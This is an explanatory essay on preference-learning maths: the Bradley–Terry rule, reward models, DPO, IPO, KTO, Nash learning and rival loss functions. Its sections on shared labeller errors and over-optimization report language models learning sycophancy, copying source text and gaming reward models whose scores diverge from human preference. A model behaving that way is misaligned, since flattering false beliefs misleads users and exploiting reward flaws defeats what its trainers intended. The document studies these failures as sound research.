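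This is still a weak test of the logistic curve in particular. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and a network trained with a normal curve could learn slightly different scores that were almost as well calibrated. A network could make up for a 10% lapse rate by keeping its score gaps below 2.9, where the logistic curve reaches 95%. Because calibration is an average, it can also hide errors. Suppose the model gives a gap of 1 to two equally common kinds of pair, and people prefer the higher-scoring answer 96% of the time for one kind and 50% for the other. The average is 73%, which is what the logistic curve predicts for a gap of 1, so the model looks perfectly calibrated although its prediction is wrong for every pair.

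Anthropic's researchers said they could trust the scores at least on text like the training data, but reinforcement learning produces different text. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers harder against an early reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The scores also favoured longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

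*CHARM* (2025) looks for a different error, a reward model's tendency to overvalue answers from particular language models. It compares the win rates implied by reward scores with those implied by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Adjusting the reward model to match the ratings reduced the discrepancy, even for chatbots not used in the adjustment. Both sets of win rates come from the same logistic formula, so the comparison can reveal biased scores but cannot test the formula.

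### Cycles and disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer one score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Raheja and Pochhi explain that cycles can arise when people judge different pairs by different qualities. A labeller might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that cycles can bias chatbot leaderboards, which commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

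Pooling the preferences of labellers who are each consistent can also create a cycle. Suppose one third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, one third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts every comparison at 50%. Its average loss is 0.69, slightly above the 0.64 of a model that predicted the true percentages, so a researcher who looked only at the loss could easily miss the problem.

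Disagreement among labellers can break the rule without producing a cycle. Suppose half the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with reward gaps of 3 between A and B and between B and C, and the other half have no preference. In the pooled data, 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Under the model the odds multiply, so 88% should prefer A to C, but only 75% do. The indifferent half has the same effect on the data as a lapse rate of 50%, so adding a lapse rate to the model could improve the fit even if no labeller pressed the wrong key.

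Reward models trained on the InstructGPT data were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate when predicting the preferences of labellers whose data had been left out of training. This suggests that labellers had broadly similar preferences. But the researchers had used a screening test to select the labellers who supplied the training data and had given them detailed instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of how far the public would agree.

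More comparisons would not necessarily show which labellers disagree with each other. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three answers, rather than pairwise choices alone. InstructGPT's researchers had collected such rankings, but the pairwise loss does not use the fact that one person made all the choices in a ranking.

Frauen and colleagues propose estimating the probability of each preference with any machine-learning method, then choosing how to turn the probabilities into a ranking. One option is the Borda score, an item's average probability of beating the others. In the example with three groups of labellers, every answer has a Borda score of 50%, so the answers still tie, but the scores accurately describe the average result without assuming a logistic curve.

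### Errors that labellers share

In the 2019 experiments on summaries, labellers consistently favoured copied text, which the researchers had not wanted. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also strongly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

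Copying made it easier to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. Under the softmax rule, their consistency would imply a large difference in value. Lowering β or adding a lapse rate would not reverse the preference. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labellers more closely.

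A more recent concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that supported the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score.

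They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less common where it scored correction higher. This supports their account of how training amplifies a bias in the rewards. The evidence that the bias came from labellers is weaker. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so some of the difference may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

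*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, the 2026 proposal to vary β between comparisons, tries to correct shared errors by changing the choice rule. A language model estimates the probability D that a labeller's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02.

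The researchers tested this on questions designed to elicit biases such as anchoring, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. After training with the adjusted method, the language model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With a fixed β, accuracy was about 1.7% whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, as expected when the reward scale is free to vary.

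Varying β can overturn a three-to-one majority because it changes the weight of each label. When two answers start with equal scores, one correct label outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs. This works only if the judge can tell which labels are biased. For the 21 biases that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore shows that an accurate judge can correct for bad labels when a reward model is trained, but it does not show that human labellers' errors follow the adjusted rule.

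### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends reward models without assuming that the choice rule is accurate. Its central idea is order consistency, meaning that the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. The paper proves that a model that predicts labels accurately enough will, with high probability, also be highly order-consistent. An ordinary classifier can therefore serve as the reward model even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

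Some uses of a reward model require only the order of its scores. A system that generates ten answers and returns the one with the highest score would make the same choice if all the scores doubled. RAFT trains a language model on its own highest-ranked answers, so adding a constant to every score has no effect and the scale matters less.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose a language model initially gives three answers equal probability and κ is 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ideal trained model gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same but the probabilities are 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. A reward model that ranks the answers correctly but deducts too little for a dangerous mistake in the second can therefore make the trained model give that answer more often.

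Average rewards also depend on the gaps, and they help determine which behaviour training encourages. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win most comparisons with correcting ones and still have a lower average reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose all the correcting answers are equally good, and four fifths of the agreeing answers beat them 70% of the time, while the remaining fifth beat them only 3% of the time. The agreeing answers win about 57% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower because a 3% win rate implies a very low reward.

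When the choice rule is wrong, the average fitted rewards can reverse the labellers' average preference. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers, of which A and B agree with the user's mistake and C and D correct it. They measure the labellers' bias by averaging the log odds over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, giving more weight to answers that the language model produces more often. This average is 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than the correcting ones.

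Labellers in the example prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time and C to B 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can order all three pairs correctly. The language model rarely produces D, so comparisons involving D have little weight in the fit. As a result, the misspecified model gets the order wrong as well as the probabilities, placing C above D despite the 94% preference for D.

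However, whether the average reward has the wrong sign depends on how one measures bias. When answers are weighted by how often they occur, agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting answers, so the fit is right to favour correction if bias is measured by votes. The average log odds favour agreement, mainly because of the 98% preference for B over D, which contributes log odds of 3.9. The researchers invented the percentages to prove that such a reversal is possible, so the example doesn't show how often it happens.

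They do give a condition that rules it out. If all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by an average of 2 percentage points, the average reward can fall short of the average log odds by at most 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22. A bias larger than this must therefore appear in the reward with the correct sign. The bound becomes much weaker as probabilities approach 0 or 1, because small errors in probability there correspond to large errors in reward.

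Order consistency also does not correct errors that labellers share. If most labellers prefer a copied summary or a flattering answer for the wrong reason, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will learn the wrong order more reliably.

### The rule in current training

Papers from 2026 still treat Bradley–Terry reward models as normal practice, and Shapira and colleagues describe fitting them to comparisons as standard in modern alignment pipelines. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over an answer's quality, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. Companies often keep their largest reward models and their data private, so outsiders can't easily check how well the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons behind deployed chatbots.

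Some training no longer needs a model of human choice. When a program can run unit tests on code or check a mathematical proof, developers can reward correct answers directly. Here, Shapira and colleagues treat a reward that favours wrong answers as a mistake in specifying the task, because there are no labellers whose preferences could explain it.

Developers can ask another language model to judge open-ended answers. If they fit a Bradley–Terry model to its comparisons, they assume that the judging model chooses by the softmax rule, and they can no longer use evidence about human error to check that assumption. Other developers keep the human comparisons and the logistic formula but train the language model on those comparisons without a separate reward model, as in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

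## Direct preference optimization and methods that drop the rule

Training with a reward model uses one exponential formula to describe how labellers choose between answers and another to describe the ideal trained language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) combined the two into a single loss, so it needs no separate reward model. DPO kept the Bradley–Terry model of labellers' choices, but researchers soon questioned whether it was necessary, and some replaced it.

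### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the usual goal of a high average reward minus a penalty, which is κ times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the trained model π gives to a prompt x. The best model for this goal is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

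Z(x) is a partition function that sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, it has about 10^470 terms, so nobody can compute it. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = κ × ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + κ × ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for two answers to one prompt, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

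r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = κ × ρ

where ρ is the log ratio ln(π*/π_ref) for the first answer minus the log ratio for the second. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, and gives the first answer a probability of σ(κ × ρ) of being preferred. DPO puts the model in training in the place of π* and minimizes

loss = −ln σ(κ × ρ)

with the preferred answer first.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 1% of the time and B 2%, and the model in training gives A 3% of the time and B 1%. A has become three times as likely and B half as likely, so ρ is ln 6, or 1.79. With κ = 0.5, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.71. The loss is 0.34 if the labeller prefers A and 1.24 if the labeller prefers B.

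Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. The DPO paper proves that, apart from such constants, every reward function corresponds to some language model, so the method can represent any preferences that a reward model could. The result requires the reference model to give every answer a positive probability, an assumption that *SquareχPO* (2025) states explicitly.

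In a test on film reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, at each distance from the reference model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People comparing DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

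### The other β

The DPO paper, like the papers on reward models, uses β for the penalty strength, which is κ here. DPO implicitly sets the rationality coefficient to 1. If labellers had a rationality coefficient of β, the predicted probability would be σ(β × κ × ρ), so the loss would depend on β and κ only through their product. An engineer who assumes β = 1 and sets κ to 0.1 minimizes the same loss as one who assumes β = 2 and sets κ to 0.05. Tuning DPO's parameter until the trained model performs well therefore doesn't measure how consistent labellers are.

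### What the derivation requires

The exponential in the formula for π* comes from the KL penalty, which engineers chose, so it would be there whatever rule labellers followed. The derivation uses only one property of the Bradley–Terry model, that preferences depend on the difference between two rewards. Taking this difference cancels Z(x).

DPO would also work with any other link function of the reward difference. If people prefer the first answer with probability F(r1 − r2), the loss is −ln F(κ × ρ), and F can be Thurstone's normal curve or the 2017 rule with its 10% chance of a random answer. For rankings of more than two answers, the DPO paper gives a version based on the Plackett–Luce model, which also works because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ln Z(x) term does not cancel when a label depends on the level of one reward. For example, it would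 remain in the probability that one of Sparrow's raters chose the phantom option.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat reward modelling as classifying which of two answers won. They show that replacing the reward difference with κ × ρ turns any loss on that difference into a loss on the language model with the same optimal solution. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss, which APRIL had used, gives SLiC, and a squared loss gives IPO, described below. Tang and colleagues assume nothing about how people choose. In their view, the reward difference appears because RLHF maximizes a single reward, which presupposes that answers can be ranked. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) also uses one general loss on score differences to cover Bradley–Terry, a generalization of Bradley–Terry, and DPO.

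So the logistic curve in DPO is a design choice. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) add in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model have the same optimal solution even if labellers violate the Bradley–Terry model, provided a best-fitting reward exists. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the errors that come from the choice rule.

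### When everyone agrees

Azar and colleagues object to how the logistic curve handles near-unanimous preferences. As with the tea drinker, 80% agreement implies a reward gap of ln 4, but unanimity implies an infinite one. So if everyone prefers A to B, the best model never gives B, however strong the penalty.

Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer A, three judgements will all favour A about half the time. The dialogue data in DPO's experiments have one label per pair, so every recorded preference is unanimous.

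Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability that the model's answer beats an answer drawn from the model that produced the data, minus the same penalty. The reward of an answer is then its average win rate, a version of the Borda score, and it can't exceed 1. For a labelled pair, the loss is

loss = (ρ − 1/(2κ))²

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one widens, while IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. The table compares their solutions when there are only two answers, equally common in the data and in the reference model. The last two columns use a very strong penalty, κ = 10.

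| People who prefer A | Reward gap, DPO | Reward gap, IPO | How often the DPO model gives A | How often the IPO model gives A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 51% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 53% | 51% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 61% | 51% |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

Here, IPO's gap is the share of people who prefer A, minus one half. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had used the same straight line for robots in 2013, and Tang and colleagues also describe the squared loss as linear regression on the probability of a preference. Neither the normal curve nor a lapse rate would have helped. The normal curve also reaches 100% only at an infinite gap, and with a lapse rate, unanimous labels still fit best when the gap is infinite.

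Suppose 80% of labellers reject an answer because it is dull and 99% reject another because it gives dangerous medical advice. DPO treats the gap between the rejected and preferred answers as more than three times as large in the second case, while IPO's straight line makes it 1.6 times as large. If labellers nearly all agree because the advice is so bad, IPO discards useful information.

The objection also concerns the optimum, which training may never reach because a network can't fit each pair separately and labels on similar pairs often conflict. In DPO's film-review test, a classifier labelled the pairs, always favouring the more positive text, so no labels conflicted, yet DPO did better than PPO. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO because engineers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward gaps finite.

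They tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, not on a language model. When one answer had beaten all the others in the data, DPO gave it a probability near 1 however strong the penalty was, while IPO stayed near the reference model if the penalty was strong. When an answer had never won, DPO drove its probability to 0. These results confirm the theory in the setting where it should hold.

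Another of their examples is less convincing. It has four answers, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth. At κ = 0.1, IPO picked the fourth answer and DPO picked the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the lopsided 99% win rate. But if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, and the fourth has the most. Something else, perhaps how the comparisons were sampled, must explain DPO's choice.

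*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Both answers could become a thousand times less likely without changing the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach a perfect IPO loss and still make the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. With κ = 0.1, this happens if the reference model gave the rejected answer more than 148 times as often as the preferred one.

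### Borrowing from prospect theory

IPO still learns from comparisons but changes the curve. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces comparisons with a label of good or bad for each answer, which is cheaper to collect. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses of money.

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point. The median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments valued a gain of z at z^0.88 and a loss of z at −2.25 × z^0.88, so a gain of $100 was worth 58 and a loss of $100 was worth −129. Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion.

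KTO adapts this as follows:

1. The reward of an answer is its log ratio, ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so it is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
2. The reference point, z0, is the average reward of the answers the model currently gives, which equals the KL divergence. Sampling new answers would be slow, so KTO estimates z0 by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and replaces a negative estimate with zero.
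3. A good answer has value σ(b × (reward − z0)), where b sets how quickly the value levels off. For a bad answer, the sign inside the brackets is reversed.
4. Training maximizes the total value, with separate weights for good and bad answers.

KTO also uses the logistic function, but to give the value of an answer rather than the probability of a choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose it because the original power function was numerically unstable. The unknown ln Z(x) does not cancel for a single answer, so KTO treats the log ratio alone as the reward and compares it with z0.

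The curve is flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores examples that the model finds very hard. With b = 0.1, a good answer whose reward is 50 below the reference point has about 1/38 the influence of one at the reference point. Like the lapse rate in 2017, this protects the model from mislabelled answers but risks ignoring correct labels that the model most needs to learn from.

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

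| Training | Mathematics | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on preferences | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's log-logistic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, good answers given half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO's lead over DPO was large here, even when KTO trained on only one answer from each pair. The two methods scored within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, KTO was about as good as DPO for models that had already been fine-tuned on good examples. Without that step, KTO was significantly better for two of three Llama models and no different for the smaller Pythia models.

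It is doubtful that KTO works because it describes people better. Its default weights are equal, which leaves out loss aversion, and the recommended range allows good answers up to one and a half times the total weight of bad ones. Halving the weight of good answers comes close to the factor of 2.25 by which people weigh losses over gains, but it did much worse on both tests. Mathematics scores also measure correctness, not agreement with anyone's choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles.

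They also prove that DPO can leave a minority's favourite answer more likely than the majority's. With a 60% majority and κ = 0.1, this happens only if the reference model favoured the minority's answer by a factor of more than 58, in which case the penalty is arguably working as engineers intended. They expect DPO to do better than KTO on data with little noise and few contradictions.

### A game between two language models

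DPO and IPO both still give each answer one score. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most theoretical work assumes a link function, which often simplifies derivations but rules out preference cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues drop the single score. They train a preference model that takes two answers together as input and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because its estimates for different pairs don't have to fit on one scale.

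Without scores there may be no best answer, so Munos and colleagues instead look for a language model that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. Such a model is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a model and the preference model determines the winner.

If the labellers who ranked the answers A, B, C now make up 40% of the total, and those who ranked them B, C, A and C, A, B make up 30% each, then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives A the highest reward. If the language model starts out giving the three answers equally often and κ is 0.05, it ends up giving A about 93% of the time, although most labellers prefer C to A. The Nash equilibrium without a penalty gives A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. No answer is preferred more than half the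 time to one drawn from this mixture.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect the diversity of people's preferences better than a single winner does, and that they change smoothly when the make-up of the population changes. But an option's share of the mixture can differ from the share of people who rank it first. In this example, B is the first choice of 30% of people but appears only 20% of the time. C is also the first choice of 30% and loses the most comparisons overall, yet it appears as often as A.

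Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats four steps:

1. The current language model writes an answer.
2. A blend of the current model and the reference model writes a rival answer to the same prompt.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer wins.
4. The current model becomes more likely to give its answer if that probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, after allowing for the KL penalty.

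They prove that a version of this converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game when the computer can store a probability for every answer. Large networks need an approximation that lacks this guarantee. Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation. For nine answers, a reward model computes nine scores, while a preference model that compares every pair makes 36 comparisons.

In a summarization experiment, the best of twelve versions of Nash learning, a version of Nash-MD, beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons judged by another language model, PaLM 2. Seven of the twelve lost to the baseline. The version trained only against the current model won 48.9% of comparisons, and the version trained only against the reference model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say their experiments were not meant to show that either Nash learning or RLHF is superior, since the two used different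 learned models of preference and they hadn't tuned the methods thoroughly.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simple form of self-play for Nash learning that is equivalent to running IPO on new answers from the model being trained. It finds that this method may be unstable and proposes a more stable version, which it applies to large language models.

### Keeping the curve without the single score

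A model can also allow cycles and keep the logistic curve. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of answers so that swapping the two reverses the sign of the score. For example, if three answers sit at equal distances around a circle and a pair's score is the sine of the angle from the first to the second, then A against B, B against C and C against A all score 0.87. If the logistic function turns scores into probabilities, each answer beats the next 70% of the time.

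Cycles don't necessarily require this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that apparent cycles in language models' preferences come from mixing several consistent rankings, as in the example of the three groups. Its model applies the Bradley–Terry rule within each ranking and adds a fixed probability of a random choice, which is the lapse rate again, now applied to language models.

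### Does dropping the rule help?

Tang and colleagues found little sign that replacing DPO's logistic curve produces better language models. Different losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, and similar results on a summarization task, once each had a suitable κ. The best κ varied a great deal, so a comparison that uses the same κ for every loss can wrongly favor one of them.

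Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models with eight methods, using the same two stages for each, and tried at least six values of the scale parameter and four learning rates per method. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse. IPO was one of these alternatives, so replacing the logistic curve with a squared loss brought no improvement.

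Performance depended most on whether the loss compared two answers or scored each separately. Methods that compared answers did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this gap to biases specific to each prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels any bias they share, just as it cancels ln Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model may therefore be useful for training mainly because it depends on the difference between rewards, and the shape of its curve may matter little.

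This is hard to reconcile with KTO's results, because KTO also judges answers separately. KTO wasn't among the eight methods compared, so the comparison does not overturn its lead in mathematics. Favourable tuning doesn't explain that lead either, because KTO's developers ran it at DPO's default learning rate, about a tenth of the rate they recommend for KTO. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) used DPO, IPO, KTO and two other methods to train chatbots to comfort people. All five worked, and some beat DPO. The best method may depend on the data, as Ethayarajh and colleagues had suggested.

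Changing the loss does not prevent over-optimization either. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports earlier research in which performance rose and then fell as models moved away from the reference model, regardless of which direct method was used to train them.

Like the 2017 experiments, these studies measure how well the trained models perform, not how well a rule predicts people's choices. A tie between the logistic and squared losses is therefore not evidence that people follow the logistic curve, but it explains why engineers have had little practical reason to abandon the curve.

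The source of the training answers may matter more. Raheja and Pochhi describe a proof that methods such as DPO and IPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, need data covering every kind of answer a model might give. Reinforcement learning that generates its own answers needs data covering only the answers the best model would give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks when it is carefully tuned and uses newly generated answers. Both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, so their choice rule can't explain the difference.

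## What rival choice rules would have cost to compute

Engineers have had little practical reason to replace the logistic loss, but that doesn't explain why researchers adopted the softmax rule. If they adopted it for its computational properties, the obvious rivals should have been harder to compute, lacked usable gradients or lost convexity. Some rivals did have these drawbacks, but the comparison differs between choices with two options and choices with more.

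### Perfect choice and random slips

Perfect choice gives the best option a probability of 1, which is easy to compute for a menu of any length once the learner knows the values. If rewards are linear, the rewards that fit every choice form a convex set, which is why Ng and Russell could use linear programming. But the log-likelihood is 0 inside the set and minus infinity outside it, so it has no useful gradient to guide a search.

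The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to add a lapse rate, as the ε-greedy rule does. A person facing K options picks one at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best:

P(best option) = 1 − ε + ε/K

P(any other option) = ε/K

Under an ε-greedy rule with two options and ε = 0.1, the person picks the better one 95% of the time. The formula has no exponentials or partition function, but options tied for best have to share the larger probability.

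The ε-greedy rule, which treats errors as random slips, would have been at least as easy to compute as the softmax for the softmax's earliest users. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler needed only the ratio of two likelihoods, not a gradient, and ε-greedy has none of the denominators that they wrongly treated as constants. Baker and colleagues compared a few possible goals in a small maze, so they didn't need gradients either. Ease of computation therefore does not explain why either group preferred the softmax to ε-greedy.

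ε-greedy is useless for gradient descent because a small change in the reward usually leaves the best option, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. With two options and ε = 0.1, each choice that isn't the best option under a given reward divides that reward's likelihood by 19, so the best-fitting reward is the one with the fewest such choices. In machine learning, this count is known as the 0–1 loss. Tang and colleagues point out that it is not convex and describe the logistic, hinge and squared losses as convex approximations to it.

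Some economists estimate preferences by counting the choices a model fails to predict. Charles Manski proposed this in 1975 as the maximum score method. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, explains that it requires only that the noise have a median of zero, so the curve linking value to choice can differ from one comparison to the next. But the error shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data, even for linear rewards, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods. A smoothed version has gradients, but its loss is not convex and may be very rough.

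The ε-greedy rule also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. A person with ε = 0.1 then chooses A over B at odds of 19 to 1. If we add an option C worth 3, A and B become equally likely, because neither is the best. Pitis lists ε-greedy as violating both the independence of irrelevant alternatives and the requirement that better actions be more probable. A learner using it could infer which option people like most but almost nothing about how the others compare.

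### Margins without probabilities

The hinge loss asks the chosen option to lead by a margin, here set to 1:

loss = max(0, 1 − d)

where d is the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one. On a longer menu, d is the lead over the best alternative. Max-margin planning finds that alternative with an ordinary route planner, so on long menus the hinge is easier to compute than the softmax. For linear rewards the loss is a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex. Its slope is −1 until the lead reaches the margin and 0 afterwards, and the kink between them causes a gradient method little trouble.

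The hinge loss therefore has all three computational advantages, but it is not a choice rule. A loss corresponds to probabilities only if exp(−loss) adds up to 1 over the possible answers. For two equally good options, the hinge loss makes exp(−loss) 0.37 for each answer, or 0.74 in total. Dividing by the total gives probabilities, but for gaps of up to 1 the result is exactly the logistic curve with β = 2.

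A psychologist applying Bayes' rule, or an engineer forecasting where a driver is going, needs probabilities and so could not have used the hinge loss. An engineer who only wants a reward for training could use it, and some did, as in APRIL and SLiC. Tang and colleagues say that any convex loss will push the reward difference towards the preferred answer if it slopes downwards where that difference is zero. The exponential loss from AdaBoost, an older classification algorithm, would also work, although nobody had used it to train a language model on preferences when they wrote.

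### The normal curve for pairs

Thurstone's rule, which economists call probit, is the closest rival to the logistic curve:

P(a over b) = Φ((v(a) − v(b)) / s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and s sets the amount of noise, as 1/β does in the softmax. Φ has no formula in elementary functions, but statistical software has long computed it with a single call. With two options, probit also has an explicit gradient, the property that Kaufmann and colleagues give as a compelling reason for the softmax. With s = 1, the derivative of ln Φ(d) is φ(d)/Φ(d), where φ is the standard normal density.

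Both rules also give a convex loss. For the logistic rule with β = 1, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)). Its second derivative, σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)), is always positive, so the loss is convex in d. With linear rewards, d is a linear function of the weights, so the loss is also convex in the weights, as is the sum of the losses from many comparisons.

For probit the loss is −ln Φ(d), and its second derivative is

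φ(d)/Φ(d)² × [φ(d) + d × Φ(d)]

The term in brackets approaches 0 as d goes to minus infinity, and its derivative is Φ(d), which is positive. The term is therefore positive everywhere, and the loss is convex. In statistical terms, Φ is log-concave. The loss is also convex for any other noise whose density is log-concave, including the uniform noise behind Akrour and colleagues' straight line. So convexity cannot explain why researchers preferred logit to probit for pairs. In any case, Christiano and colleagues added a lapse rate and a neural network, which made their loss non-convex.

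The logistic and probit losses differ most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If we divide the reward gap by 1.7, the normal curve stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. But when a person rejects an option that the reward places 5 units ahead, the logistic loss is about 5.0 and the probit loss is about 6.4. The gradients differ by a larger ratio, at 0.99 and 1.90. At a gap of 10, they are 1.00 and 3.55, because the logistic loss grows linearly with the gap while the probit loss grows roughly with its square.

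Wrong labels therefore do more damage under probit than under the logistic rule. When the gap between two options is 5, one wrong label offsets 148 correct ones under the logistic rule and 610 under probit. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the largest gap that can be fitted between two options is 4.6 under the logistic rule and 4.0 under probit.

No convex loss can do fundamentally better than the logistic one here, because once a convex loss starts rising, it must keep rising at least linearly. Tang and colleagues mention the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(d))², which has proved robust to outliers. It is only 0.99 at a contradicted gap of 5 and never exceeds 1. They group it with the convex losses, but it can't be convex because it is bounded.

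The logistic curve's tolerance of bad labels is a modest reason to prefer it for pairs, but nobody in preference learning seems to have given that reason. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, citing work on chess ratings, attributes the choice of curve to "a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience". However, a better fit to chess results is not evidence about how people compare two chatbot answers.

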